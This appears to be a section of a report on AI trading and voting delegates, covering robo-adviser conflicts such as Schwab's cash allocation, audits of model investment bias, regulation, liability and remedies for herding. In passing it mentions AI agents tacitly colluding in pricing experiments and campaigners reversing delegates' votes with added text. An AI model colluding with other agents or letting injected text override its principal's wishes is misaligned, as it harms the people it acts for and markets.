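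Most small accounts lack the borrowed money that drove the losses of 2007. An investor who owns shares outright never has to sell them to repay a lender. Options are a partial exception, and Robinhood's agents can now trade them. An option's buyer risks only its price, but the dealer who sells it may protect itself by buying shares as they rise and selling them as they fall. The task force described options traders who did this in 1987 and compared them to portfolio insurers. If thousands of delegates bought the same option, dealers' trades could move the share price more than the delegates' own money would.

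AI delegates can act on a news story, a rumour or a company's filing, as well as on the prices, volumes or losses that triggered the programs at the centre of the three episodes. Thousands of delegates could therefore sell at once before the price has moved, as they did after the false headline in a simulated market. Delegates that share a model are more likely to read an ambiguous story the same way. If the story is true, the price adjusts sooner, much as it did when currency programs closed gaps. A misreading could cause a fall that reverses once better-informed buyers arrive.

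Those buyers are usually plentiful for large companies' shares during trading hours, but scarce for small companies' shares and at night. They can disappear even in large markets. During the flash crash, many dealers who normally fill small investors' orders off the exchange sent those orders to public exchanges that were running out of buyers.

Small investors were among the victims that day. Many had left stop-loss orders, which became instructions to sell at whatever price was available, and some sold for almost nothing. The exchanges later cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who sold at half price bore the loss, even though most of the affected shares had recovered by about 3 p.m.

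## Robo-advisers and the provider's own interests

Robo-advisers are automated services that choose and rebalance a client's portfolio by fixed rules. They mostly buy shares after prices fall, whereas portfolio insurers sold. They have also been managing small investors' money, and earning money from how they manage it, for longer than AI delegates have.

A new client fills in a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. The service turns the answers into a risk score and assigns the client one of a few model portfolios, usually a mix of share and bond funds. It then trades under standing authority, restoring the chosen mix whenever market movements change it. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) describes Vanguard's service as the largest to combine automation with human advisers. Vanguard sorts clients into five plans. A human adviser can adjust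 the plan within set limits before the client accepts it, and the program reviews each account every quarter.

### Who gained from automated advice

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a simpler tool at an Indian brokerage. It proposed new portfolio weights for the stocks a client already owned and up to 15 widely traded stocks the brokerage picked. The client could place all the trades with one click. Clients who had held few stocks ended up with more stocks, less volatile portfolios and better returns.

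The gains were uneven. In a 2018 version of the paper, D'Acunto and colleagues report that clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held. Those with more than ten traded more after using the tool, but their returns did not improve. Monthly brokerage fees rose by about 15% on average, but the rise was statistically significant only among already diversified clients. The brokerage therefore earned its extra fees mainly from the clients who gained least, though nothing suggests that it designed the tool with that aim.

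Clients may start using a tool when they are already changing their habits. To allow for this, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who tried it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. Most of the results held, but the fall in risk disappeared. This comparison is still imperfect, because people who agree to try a tool may differ from people who miss a call.

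### How alike the portfolios became

Rossi, an academic, and Utkus, who worked at Vanguard, followed more than 80,000 Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments before joining its robo-adviser. A year before joining, the middle 80% of clients had between 25% and 100% of their money in shares. Afterwards, the middle 80% had between 40% and 85%. Clients also held similar funds after joining, with about 72% of their money in low-cost index funds for American and foreign shares and bonds.

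These clients had kept only 3% of their wealth in individual shares beforehand, so they gave up little judgement about particular companies. An index fund also spreads money across a whole market, so its buyers share the market's ups and downs but not a mistaken opinion about one company. An AI delegate that picks individual shares for thousands of people does not protect them from sharing such a mistake.

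The portfolio a robo-adviser recommends depends more on the firm than on the client. The research firm Morningstar gave seven robo-advisers two investor profiles whose time horizons were 18 years apart. ThinkAdvisor's *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile* (2023) reports that four of them recommended the same portfolio for both, while portfolios for the same client varied widely between firms. Spreading clients across several firms therefore keeps some variety in their portfolios. Using several providers may help less with AI delegates, since models from rival companies share many of their errors.

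### Buying after a fall

Suppose a fund keeps a fraction s of its money in shares and the rest in bonds. If shares outperform bonds by a fraction r, the fund must sell shares worth about this fraction of its original value to restore the mix:

s × (1 − s) × r

If shares fall instead, r is negative and the fund buys. The $100 million pension fund in the portfolio insurance example held 60% in shares and had to sell $12 million of them after a 10% fall. A fund that rebalanced to 60% would have bought $2.4 million.

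Target-date funds, which many Americans use to save for retirement, follow the same principle. Together with similar balanced funds, they held almost $6 trillion in 2021. *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* (Parker, Schoar and Sun, 2023) found that target-date funds' rebalancing offset about 20% of the money that other investors moved into and out of mutual funds to chase recent returns. Shares that these funds held more heavily rose slightly less in strong months. The effect on the whole market was too small to detect, but later research by Parker and Sun found that the funds' trading steadied American share prices during the pandemic.

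This steadying has a cost when a price change is justified. If shares fall because companies' prospects have worsened, automatic buying delays the adjustment.

Rebalancing can also disturb prices when many funds do it at once. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, estimated when large funds would need to rebalance by tracking a simulated portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. When the need to sell shares was one standard deviation higher, share returns were about 0.17 percentage points lower the next day, and the effect almost entirely reversed within two weeks. They put the cost to investors at about $16 billion a year, partly because other traders can predict the orders and trade first. Randomizing the schedules removed most of that cost in their calculations. They did not observe every fund's trades, and the funds were mostly large institutions,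 so the estimates are evidence of what a shared timetable can do but do not measure the effect of robo-advisers.

AI delegates might not buy after a fall. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes a shift from periodic rebalancing to agents that read the news, form a view, check the risk and trade at any hour. These agents use the same process for every client. Such an agent might treat a fall as bad news and sell, as some models did in the simulated crashes.

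### How Schwab earned money from clients' cash

A provider's influence is easiest to measure when a setting applies to many clients and affects the firm's income. At Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, the robo-adviser of the American brokerage Charles Schwab, one such setting was the share of each portfolio kept in cash. It ranged from 6% to 29.4% between March 2015 and November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

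Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held and that the service sought optimal returns. It advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. But its own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

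Suppose a client has $50,000 with 15% in cash, and the bank earns 2% on its loans and pays the client 0.2%. The firm keeps the difference, which is $135 a year, or 0.27% of the account. The client can see the cash in the account but is never billed for the $135. Vanguard openly charged most clients a similar amount, 0.30%. At the same interest rates, a portfolio with 29.4% in cash earns the firm almost five times as much as one with 6%.

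In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to NYU Law, the total included a $135 million penalty and $45.9 million in disgorgement, the surrender of improper gains; the remaining $6 million or so was interest. The subsidiaries also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the cash level was really based on "how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab defended offering free advice in exchange for the right to hold some of a client's money in cash, which can be fair, but only if clients know what it costs them.

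Schwab's conflict was not unusual. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), a review of the field, notes that robo-advisers often favour their parent companies' funds and that most use scoring systems clients can't inspect. Proxy advisers that sell consulting to the companies they assess have a similar conflict.

### Where an AI delegate's provider could profit

An AI delegate gives its provider more such settings. The table lists how each could earn money and what an auditor could measure.

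| Design choice | How the provider could gain | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | Lower running costs, or a deal with the model's maker | How many customers keep the default, and how their results compare |
| Paid data feeds | Subscription income | Returns with and without the feed, after its cost |
| Preferred products | Fees on its own funds, or interest on idle cash | How often rival delegates choose the same products for the same customer |
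| Order routing | Payments from the dealers who fill the orders | The prices customers get, and how often they trade |
| Token fees | A charge for each unit of text the model processes | The amount of text processed for each useful decision |

These conflicts are possible, but they do not show that any provider has exploited them. For example, Robinhood's decision to make one model free for a few months steers customers towards it, whatever the company's motive.

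Small charges matter a great deal in small accounts. A $5 monthly data feed costs $60 a year, or 4% of the $1,500 in an average Robinhood agent account. The feed would have to add four percentage points to the account's annual return to cover its cost.

Providers can also have opposite incentives. A company that charges by the token earns more if a delegate checks the market constantly and reasons at length. A broker that pays to run the model saves money if the delegate reasons as little as possible. If the broker also earns money on each order, it gains from frequent trading, as the Indian brokerage did.

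### Audits of AI investment advice

Researchers have begun to measure which investments models favour. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put each of 16,200 prompts to seven models five times, giving 567,000 samples. The prompts asked for shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products or a mixture, and varied details such as budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and market conditions.

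The Gini index measures concentration. It is 0 if every product a model mentions gets the same amount and approaches 1 if a few products get nearly everything. The index averaged about 0.93 across models and types of investment, and 0.95 for shares. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to reduce bias did not remove the preferences.

A high Gini index is weak evidence of bias on its own. A fund that tracked the market would also score high, because a few companies make up much of the market's value. The index also counts only products that the model recommended at least once, so a model that always split the money equally between Apple and Microsoft would score 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which named 2,961 different shares, scored 0.91. A better test would compare each company's share of the recommendations with its share of the market's value.

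Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested what models do when the evidence is balanced. They chose 427 large American companies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each one. Every argument predicted a 5% rise or a 5% fall. Six other models then chose ten times between buying and selling, with the arguments in random order. The preference score for each company was

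|number of buys − number of sells| / 10

Eight buys and two sells would give a preference score of 0.6. Llama 4 Scout's average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 depending on the industry, and GPT-4.1's from 0.34 to 0.48. Choosing by coin toss would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's preferences were much weaker than they appear from its scores.

Most of the models had stronger preferences about the largest companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a preference for large companies and attribute it to the training data containing more text about them. However, the score measures only how strong a model's preference is, not whether it is for buying or selling.

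The researchers then strengthened the evidence against each model's preference. In one version, a model that preferred to buy a share might see two arguments for buying and three for selling. In another, each side had the same number of arguments, but the opposing ones predicted a 10% move instead of 5%. The models often kept to their original choice. A delegate that did this could keep buying a share after the facts had changed, and so could every other delegate running on the same model.

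Both audits used models that are now old. The shared optimism among models in Zhang's 2026 ledger suggests that models still have common leanings, although that study didn't test why they recommended buying.

### Profit, training data and the customer's wishes

A delegate's order to put 30% of a customer's money into Microsoft shares would look the same whatever the reason for it. The provider may earn something from that choice, as Schwab did from cash. The model's training data may have contained far more praise of Microsoft than of smaller companies. Or the customer may have asked for large technology companies.

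An auditor can look for a profit motive by checking whether the advice changes when the provider's income from a product changes but the customer's circumstances do not. The auditor can also compare models from different providers. Models from six companies favoured Apple, and most of those companies have no obvious way to profit when someone buys Apple shares, so training data is a likelier explanation than profit. It would be more suspicious if Google's model recommended shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, more often than rival models did.

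Training can change a robo-adviser's advice in ways the provider never intended. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews, then had them choose between a safe bond and a risky share. The copy trained on favourable reviews chose the share 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on unfavourable ones. A routine update could therefore change how much risk thousands of customers take, even if its training text was unrelated to finance.

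An auditor can test whether a preference is the customer's by changing the instructions. If the instructions ask for energy companies and the delegate still buys technology shares, the preference came from somewhere else. When customers want technology shares, their similar orders reflect real demand, and it would be wrong to count them as bias.

A provider that discovers a profitable bias in its model and doesn't correct it has a conflict of interest, even though the bias arose by accident.

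### What personalised advice can hide

Standard test prompts leave out most of the information a personal assistant has. In Zheng's main experiment, eight OpenAI models described what an unrelated image brought to mind, then chose between a bond and a share. The bond always paid $3, while the share either paid or lost $10. The models had to infer from earlier results whether the share was a good one, which paid three times in four, or a bad one, which lost three times in four. Positive images made the models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the share than negative ones did.

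The images barely affected the models' estimates of whether the share was good, which stayed close to the correct probability, so an audit of those estimates alone would have missed the problem. The effect was weaker in more advanced models, but a delegate's memory of a customer's conversations contains far more irrelevant material than one picture. Zheng notes that such distortions may cancel out if they differ between users, but not if they come from a shared interface or prompt, which the provider controls.

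An audit that questions a model directly misses the broker's instructions, data feeds and list of approved products. Testing the finished service would cover these, but personalisation makes the answers harder to judge. If an assistant keeps 12% of one customer's money in cash and 18% of another's, both figures may be defensible, and there is no standard portfolio to compare them with.

Suppose a provider adds one percentage point of cash to every portfolio, and the right amount varies between customers with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average across 100 randomly chosen accounts has a standard error of 10/√100, or one point, so the extra cash would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Across 10,000 accounts the standard error is 0.1 points, and an auditor who knew what the average should be could detect the extra cash, which would amount to $10 million on $1 billion of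 customers' money. The provider can run this check on every account it manages, while an outsider with a few hundred test accounts would probably find nothing.

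## Rules and designs meant to keep delegates independent

Regulators can demand account records that outside auditors don't see. So far they have relied on rules for fund managers, brokers and proxy advisers. No federal rule in the United States limits how many votes or trades one AI model may direct.

| Measure | Status | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SEC guidance on fund managers' votes, December 2026 | Explains an existing legal duty | Correlated choices |
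| Executive order on proxy advisers, December 2025 | Orders a review of existing rules | Influence by providers |
| Texas law on proxy advisers, 2025 | A judge blocked enforcement against ISS and Glass Lewis in August 2025 | Influence by providers |
| SEC proposal on predictive tools, 2023 | Withdrawn in 2025 | Influence by providers |
| House Democrats' letter on trading agents, June 2026 | Questions without legal force | Correlated choices and influence by providers |
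| Financial Stability Board's sound practices, June 2026 | Draft, open for comment | Dependence on shared models |

None of these measures deals with collusion. American antitrust law does, but a violation generally requires an agreement between competitors, which tacit collusion lacks by definition.

### Fund managers who don't have to vote

The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued on 2 December 2026, says that fund managers do not have to vote on everything. They had turned to proxy advisers partly because they thought they did. The manager of an index fund, or of another fund that follows fixed rules, can agree with its client not to vote, to abstain on everything, or to vote only on certain matters such as mergers, provided it discloses the arrangement and gets the client's informed consent. When the client is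 a mutual fund, the fund's board decides how much voting authority the manager has, so the manager need not ask the fund's investors.

If managers who would only have copied an adviser don't vote, fewer correlated votes are counted, but some companies may struggle to hold a valid meeting. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would fall short of the required attendance if index funds didn't take part. Managers can avoid this problem by voting "abstain", because abstentions count towards attendance.

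*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two other options in the guidance. In mirror voting, a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or pick a voting policy, and the fund divides its votes accordingly.

Mirror voting takes the judgement of the fund or its adviser out of the result, but it gives everyone else's votes more weight. Suppose index funds own 25% of a company and vote their shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Each other vote then counts for a third more. If shareholders with 15% of the company all follow one AI model, they control 20% of the vote that decides the outcome. Mirroring therefore helps only if the remaining shareholders are more independent than the funds were.

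Pass-through voting could bring in judgements that fund managers never hear. By 31 July 2026, 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion had joined Vanguard's programme, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier, according to Almazora. But investors holding about two thirds of the money chose one of two policies, either one that follows company boards (38%) or the funds' own policy (28%). Pass-through voting is the obvious way for personal AI delegates to vote on shares that people own through funds, and the same concentration could return if most of those delegates ran on a few models.

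The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, went further in a speech the next day, urging managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). This is the closest any official statement comes to addressing correlated votes, but it is a request and sets no limit. A manager could satisfy it by dropping ISS, then take every recommendation from one AI tool.

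### Rules for proxy advisers

Executive Order 14366, which President Trump issued on 11 December 2025, told regulators to review their rules on proxy advisers. Mayer Brown's *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026) explains that the SEC must consider requiring more disclosure of advisers' recommendations, methods and conflicts of interest. That could help clients notice an adviser's bias. It would do less to prevent clients of the same adviser from sharing its errors, since a client can know how a proxy adviser such as ISS reaches its recommendations and still follow all of them.

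Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires proxy advisers to disclose when their advice is based on non-financial aims. In some circumstances, they must also notify clients, the company and the state's attorney general when they give different clients conflicting advice. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law against them. The second requirement could reduce independence, because advisers might give every client the same advice to avoid extra paperwork and legal risk.

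### A withdrawn proposal and an unanswered letter

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and investment advisers use to guide investors. Firms would have had to find any conflict that put their interests ahead of their clients' and then eliminate or neutralise it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The rule would probably have covered a setting like Schwab's cash allocation, which earned the firm money. It would have done little about a model that recommends Apple to everyone because of its training data, if the broker gains nothing from the choice.

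Foster and Sherman (2026), two House Democrats, wrote to the SEC on 23 June asking it to return to that proposal, and five colleagues also signed the letter. Their 13 questions to Atkins included whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or goals would herd, whether it had required position limits, trade approvals or transaction logs, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They asked for answers by 31 July, but as members of the minority party they could not compel any. No reply had become public by early December.

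According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, Atkins said that the SEC will look at how firms govern and explain their AI models and will not dictate which ones they use. That makes a rule requiring brokers to spread customers across several models unlikely for now.

### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England has been more direct about correlated trading. Its Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. In April the Bank replied that it was already running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

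Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Agents of change* that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Possible remedies include a switch that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. Breeden also said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so the warning is about what could happen in the future.

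Supervisors lack the data to judge how close that danger is. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, said in October 2025 that correlations between markets and dependence on outside suppliers were particularly hard to monitor because data were limited and AI systems were opaque. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), these cover how institutions select models, how humans oversee AI, and how boards manage its risks.

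Practices designed for institutions would miss part of the retail market. When customers connect an outside assistant to a brokerage account, they choose the model, and the bank or broker may not know which one. A supervisor could ask every firm about its own models and still not learn that half of all small investors were using the same outside model.

### Who pays when a delegate errs

In February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes the incident and compares the terms of five companies that offer trading agents: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five leave the customer with the risk of a bad decision. The American scheme that protects brokerage customers replaces up to $500,000 in missing assets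 when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover a fall in value or a trade that the customer never intended.

Robinhood tells customers who connect an outside agent that "all investment decisions are yours", and its position is that hosting an agent is not financial advice. Regulation Best Interest requires American brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but that duty doesn't arise if an agent's suggestion is not the broker's recommendation.

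Robinhood can defend this position more easily when the customer brings an outside agent. For the agents now built into its app, Robinhood chooses which models to offer and which one to make free, so it has more influence over what customers buy. Neither the SEC nor the courts have settled whether that makes a difference. Robinhood can't settle the question with a disclaimer, because federal securities law voids contract terms that waive its protections. FINRA, the American brokers' own regulator, confirms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that existing rules still apply when brokers use AI, but leaves open what happens when customers use it.

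The model's developer is even less exposed to liability. Foster and Sherman observe that AI firms have so far operated largely outside securities regulation, and ask when such a firm would have to register as a broker or adviser.

Fund managers can't pass on responsibility in the same way. Under the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019), a manager who follows outside advice must still vote in the client's best interest and investigate enough to avoid relying on seriously inaccurate or incomplete information. That duty is the same whether the advice came from a person or a program, so a manager whose AI tool miscounts a director's other jobs should not expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the tool. Daly, the SEC official who oversees fund managers, has said that managers may use AI for voting if they provide training, human oversight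 and a way to audit it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*.

The discussion so far concerns one delegate's mistake and one principal's loss, but many delegates acting alike can also cause losses. If 10,000 delegates sell the same small company's shares on a false rumour, each may be following its owner's instructions perfectly. An investor without a delegate who had to sell that afternoon would also lose money and have nobody obvious to sue. The model's provider is best placed to foresee this pattern, but current terms give it no financial reason to look for it.

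### Mixing models

Delegates can be made more independent by using several models instead of one. In the example of 200 voters who follow advice in an electorate of 1,001, splitting those 200 between two independent models raised the chance of a correct majority from 70% to 91%. Real models are much less independent than the two in that example. At the average error correlation in Kohli's audit of AI judges, four models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. In the simulated market, a false headline made all three kinds of agent sell.

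Mixing providers works better against the influence of any one provider. If four providers split the market equally, a faulty update at one of them, or a payment to favor some option, affects a quarter of delegates instead of all of them. Mixing may also weaken collusion, though in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, differences in goals and data weakened it while a difference in model size did not.

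Spreading delegates across different models would leave some people with a weaker one, and accuracy mattered more than variety in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. A broker that assigned customers to weaker models to benefit the market would struggle to reconcile this with any duty to those customers. Brokers could sacrifice less by choosing equally good models that tend to err on different questions, and by varying the models' data and instructions.

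### Asking the principal first

An assistant could ask for and record the principal's own view before giving advice. The principal could then compare that view with the recommendation, and any disagreement between the two would show where further research is worthwhile.

In the earlier example, if 200 voters would otherwise follow one model and this question led half of them to judge independently, the chance of a correct majority would rise from 70% to 81%. The evidence that people would respond this way is weak. Habermolt's agents gave more varied opinions after topic interviews, but the sample was small. The Aarau experiment better supports asking about the specific choice, because the AI ballots became much less accurate without voters' project preferences.

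Answering the question takes time, and most people delegate to save time. Many will skip it or drop their answer as soon as the assistant disagrees. Others will have formed their view in an earlier conversation with the same assistant, so their answer may just repeat the model's opinion. The question also suits some decisions better than others. For example, a shareholder may know what pay is decent but have nothing useful to say about a company's accounting.

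### Approving each action

Robinhood's agents ask for approval by default. This protects a customer from a gross mistake, such as an order for 3,000 shares instead of 300. In a panic, it could also spread out orders, since people check their phones at different times.

Approval adds an independent judgement only if people think before they approve, but few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents had written. Breeden considers a human check on every action "unlikely to be realistic". An agent that places 20 orders a day would need 20 decisions from its owner, who would probably switch approval off or stop reading the requests.

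Selective approval looks more promising. Funds on Glass Lewis's platform were much more likely to vote by hand when a meeting was contentious, which suggests that people will step in if alerted to an unusual decision. A delegate could request approval when an order is large, when the evidence is a single unconfirmed story, or when its choice conflicts with what the principal has said before. But this depends on the delegate recognizing when approval is needed. If every copy of a model misses the same warning sign, none of their owners will receive a request.

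### Random delays

Delays address the danger of many traders acting at once. They do nothing for elections.

Harvey and colleagues calculated that randomising when large funds rebalance would remove most of the cost of rebalancing on a shared timetable. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, spreading out the agents' decisions prevented most crashes when there were 400 agents but very few when there were 600.

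The number of agents matters because a delay spreads sales out without cancelling any. In that market, selling 200 shares a second lowered the price by about 2.6%. At that rate, 400 agents with 300 shares each need at least ten minutes to sell them all, and 4,000 agents need at least 100. The right delay therefore depends on how many other delegates are about to sell, which no single delegate knows.

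If the news prompting the sales is true, the customers whose orders are delayed longest get the worst prices. Faster traders may also notice the first sales and sell ahead of the rest, as some did with the portfolio insurers in 1987. If only one broker delayed orders, its rivals' customers could trade first, so a common rule is more plausible than voluntary adoption.

### Limits on positions and losses

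Robinhood already confines an agent to the money in its own account, and Finder reports that Coinbase lets customers cap the size of trades and restrict which assets an agent may use. These limits reduce how much one customer can lose. In simulation, a loss limit also made crashes smaller, as long as it stopped the agent from trading and did not sell the agent's shares.

Limits on trading agents need to sit outside the model, where a mistaken or manipulated model can't override them. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found none with a halt that worked without waiting for the model to respond. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The study covered research designs that builders copy, and brokers' commercial systems may be better.

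A limit on each account does little to limit customers' combined holdings. If a broker caps every customer at $150 in a small company's shares, 20,000 customers can still hold $3 million between them, which may be enough to move the price. A cap on the combined holdings of one model's users would limit the total, but somebody would have to decide which customers to turn away once the cap was reached. Brokers also see only their own accounts. An AI company whose model serves customers at five brokers might be able to add up the positions, but it would have to collect more of the customers' financial data.

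### Disclosing which model cast a vote

When 200 of 1,001 voters follow a model that is wrong, the overall result can look ordinary. If the organisers published totals by model, anyone could see that those 200 voters all chose one side, while the other 801 favoured the opposite side by about 441 to 360. This would be a good reason to check the model before acting on the result, though not proof that it was wrong. Supervisors could use similar figures for trading to fill part of the data gap that the Financial Stability Board described.

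Campaigners could also use the figures to see which model to target with the kind of added text that reversed votes in Hall's trials. Publishing totals only after the vote would only reduce this problem, since most users will keep the same model for the next vote. In a secret ballot, totals for small groups could also reveal individual votes. If three people in a town used a rare model and all voted the same way, the total would reveal how each of them voted.

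Delegates may also share things that a model's name doesn't show, such as data sources and default instructions. Organisers would learn more by recording these too, but that would mean more paperwork and more opportunities for false declarations.

### A duty of loyalty

Legislators could require a delegate's provider to put the principal's interests first, as American law already requires of investment advisers. The best evidence for such a rule is the Schwab case, in which the SEC could recover money for harmed clients because Schwab owed them an adviser's duties and had misled them. But enforcement came years after the clients had lost the returns.

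Compliance would cost money, and small providers might leave the market, which would concentrate delegates on fewer models. A company can also accept a narrow form of the duty to put clients first. Coinbase offers one product that is registered as an adviser and has this duty, but according to Finder, it needs the user's approval for every action and leaves users fully responsible for their trades.

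A perfectly loyal delegate is not necessarily independent. In Malenko and Malenko's model, each shareholder's best choice can make the group's decision worse, and a loyal delegate would make the same choice for its principal. A duty of loyalty may even make delegates more similar. The SEC's 2003 rule on conflicts of interest, for example, gave fund managers a reason to rely on the same two advisers. If a court accepted the use of one well-known AI model as proof of careful advice, providers would have a strong reason to use it.

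### Counting a bloc as less than its size

The most direct remedy is to give correlated votes less weight. In theory, if the 200 followers of one model counted as a single vote, the other 801 voters would decide almost every ballot, and the majority would be right about 99.8% of the time instead of 70%.

The same rule does serious harm when a vote is about preferences. Suppose 550 of 1,001 residents want a swimming pool, and 200 of them vote through delegates that run on one model and report their wishes accurately. If those 200 ballots count as one, the pool loses by 451 to 351. Partial discounts can be almost as severe. With an error correlation of 0.4, the effective-number formula counts 200 votes as about two and a half. Organisers would also have to estimate that correlation from past votes, in which shared errors and shared wishes can look the same.

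Voters could avoid the discount by reading a model's recommendation and filling in the ballot themselves. The rule would then penalise people who were open about using a delegate, and perhaps those whose disabilities made voting by hand difficult. In a public election it would also conflict with the principle that each person's vote counts equally.

Milder versions of discounting include mirror voting, which lets a large shareholder voluntarily give up its own influence. For budgets, the method of equal shares that Aarau used keeps a bloc with a fifth of the voters from directing much more than a fifth of the money, while still counting every member. A yes-or-no vote can't divide the result this way. Discounting is easiest to justify for panels of AI judges or forecasters, because they answer questions of fact and no principal loses a vote.
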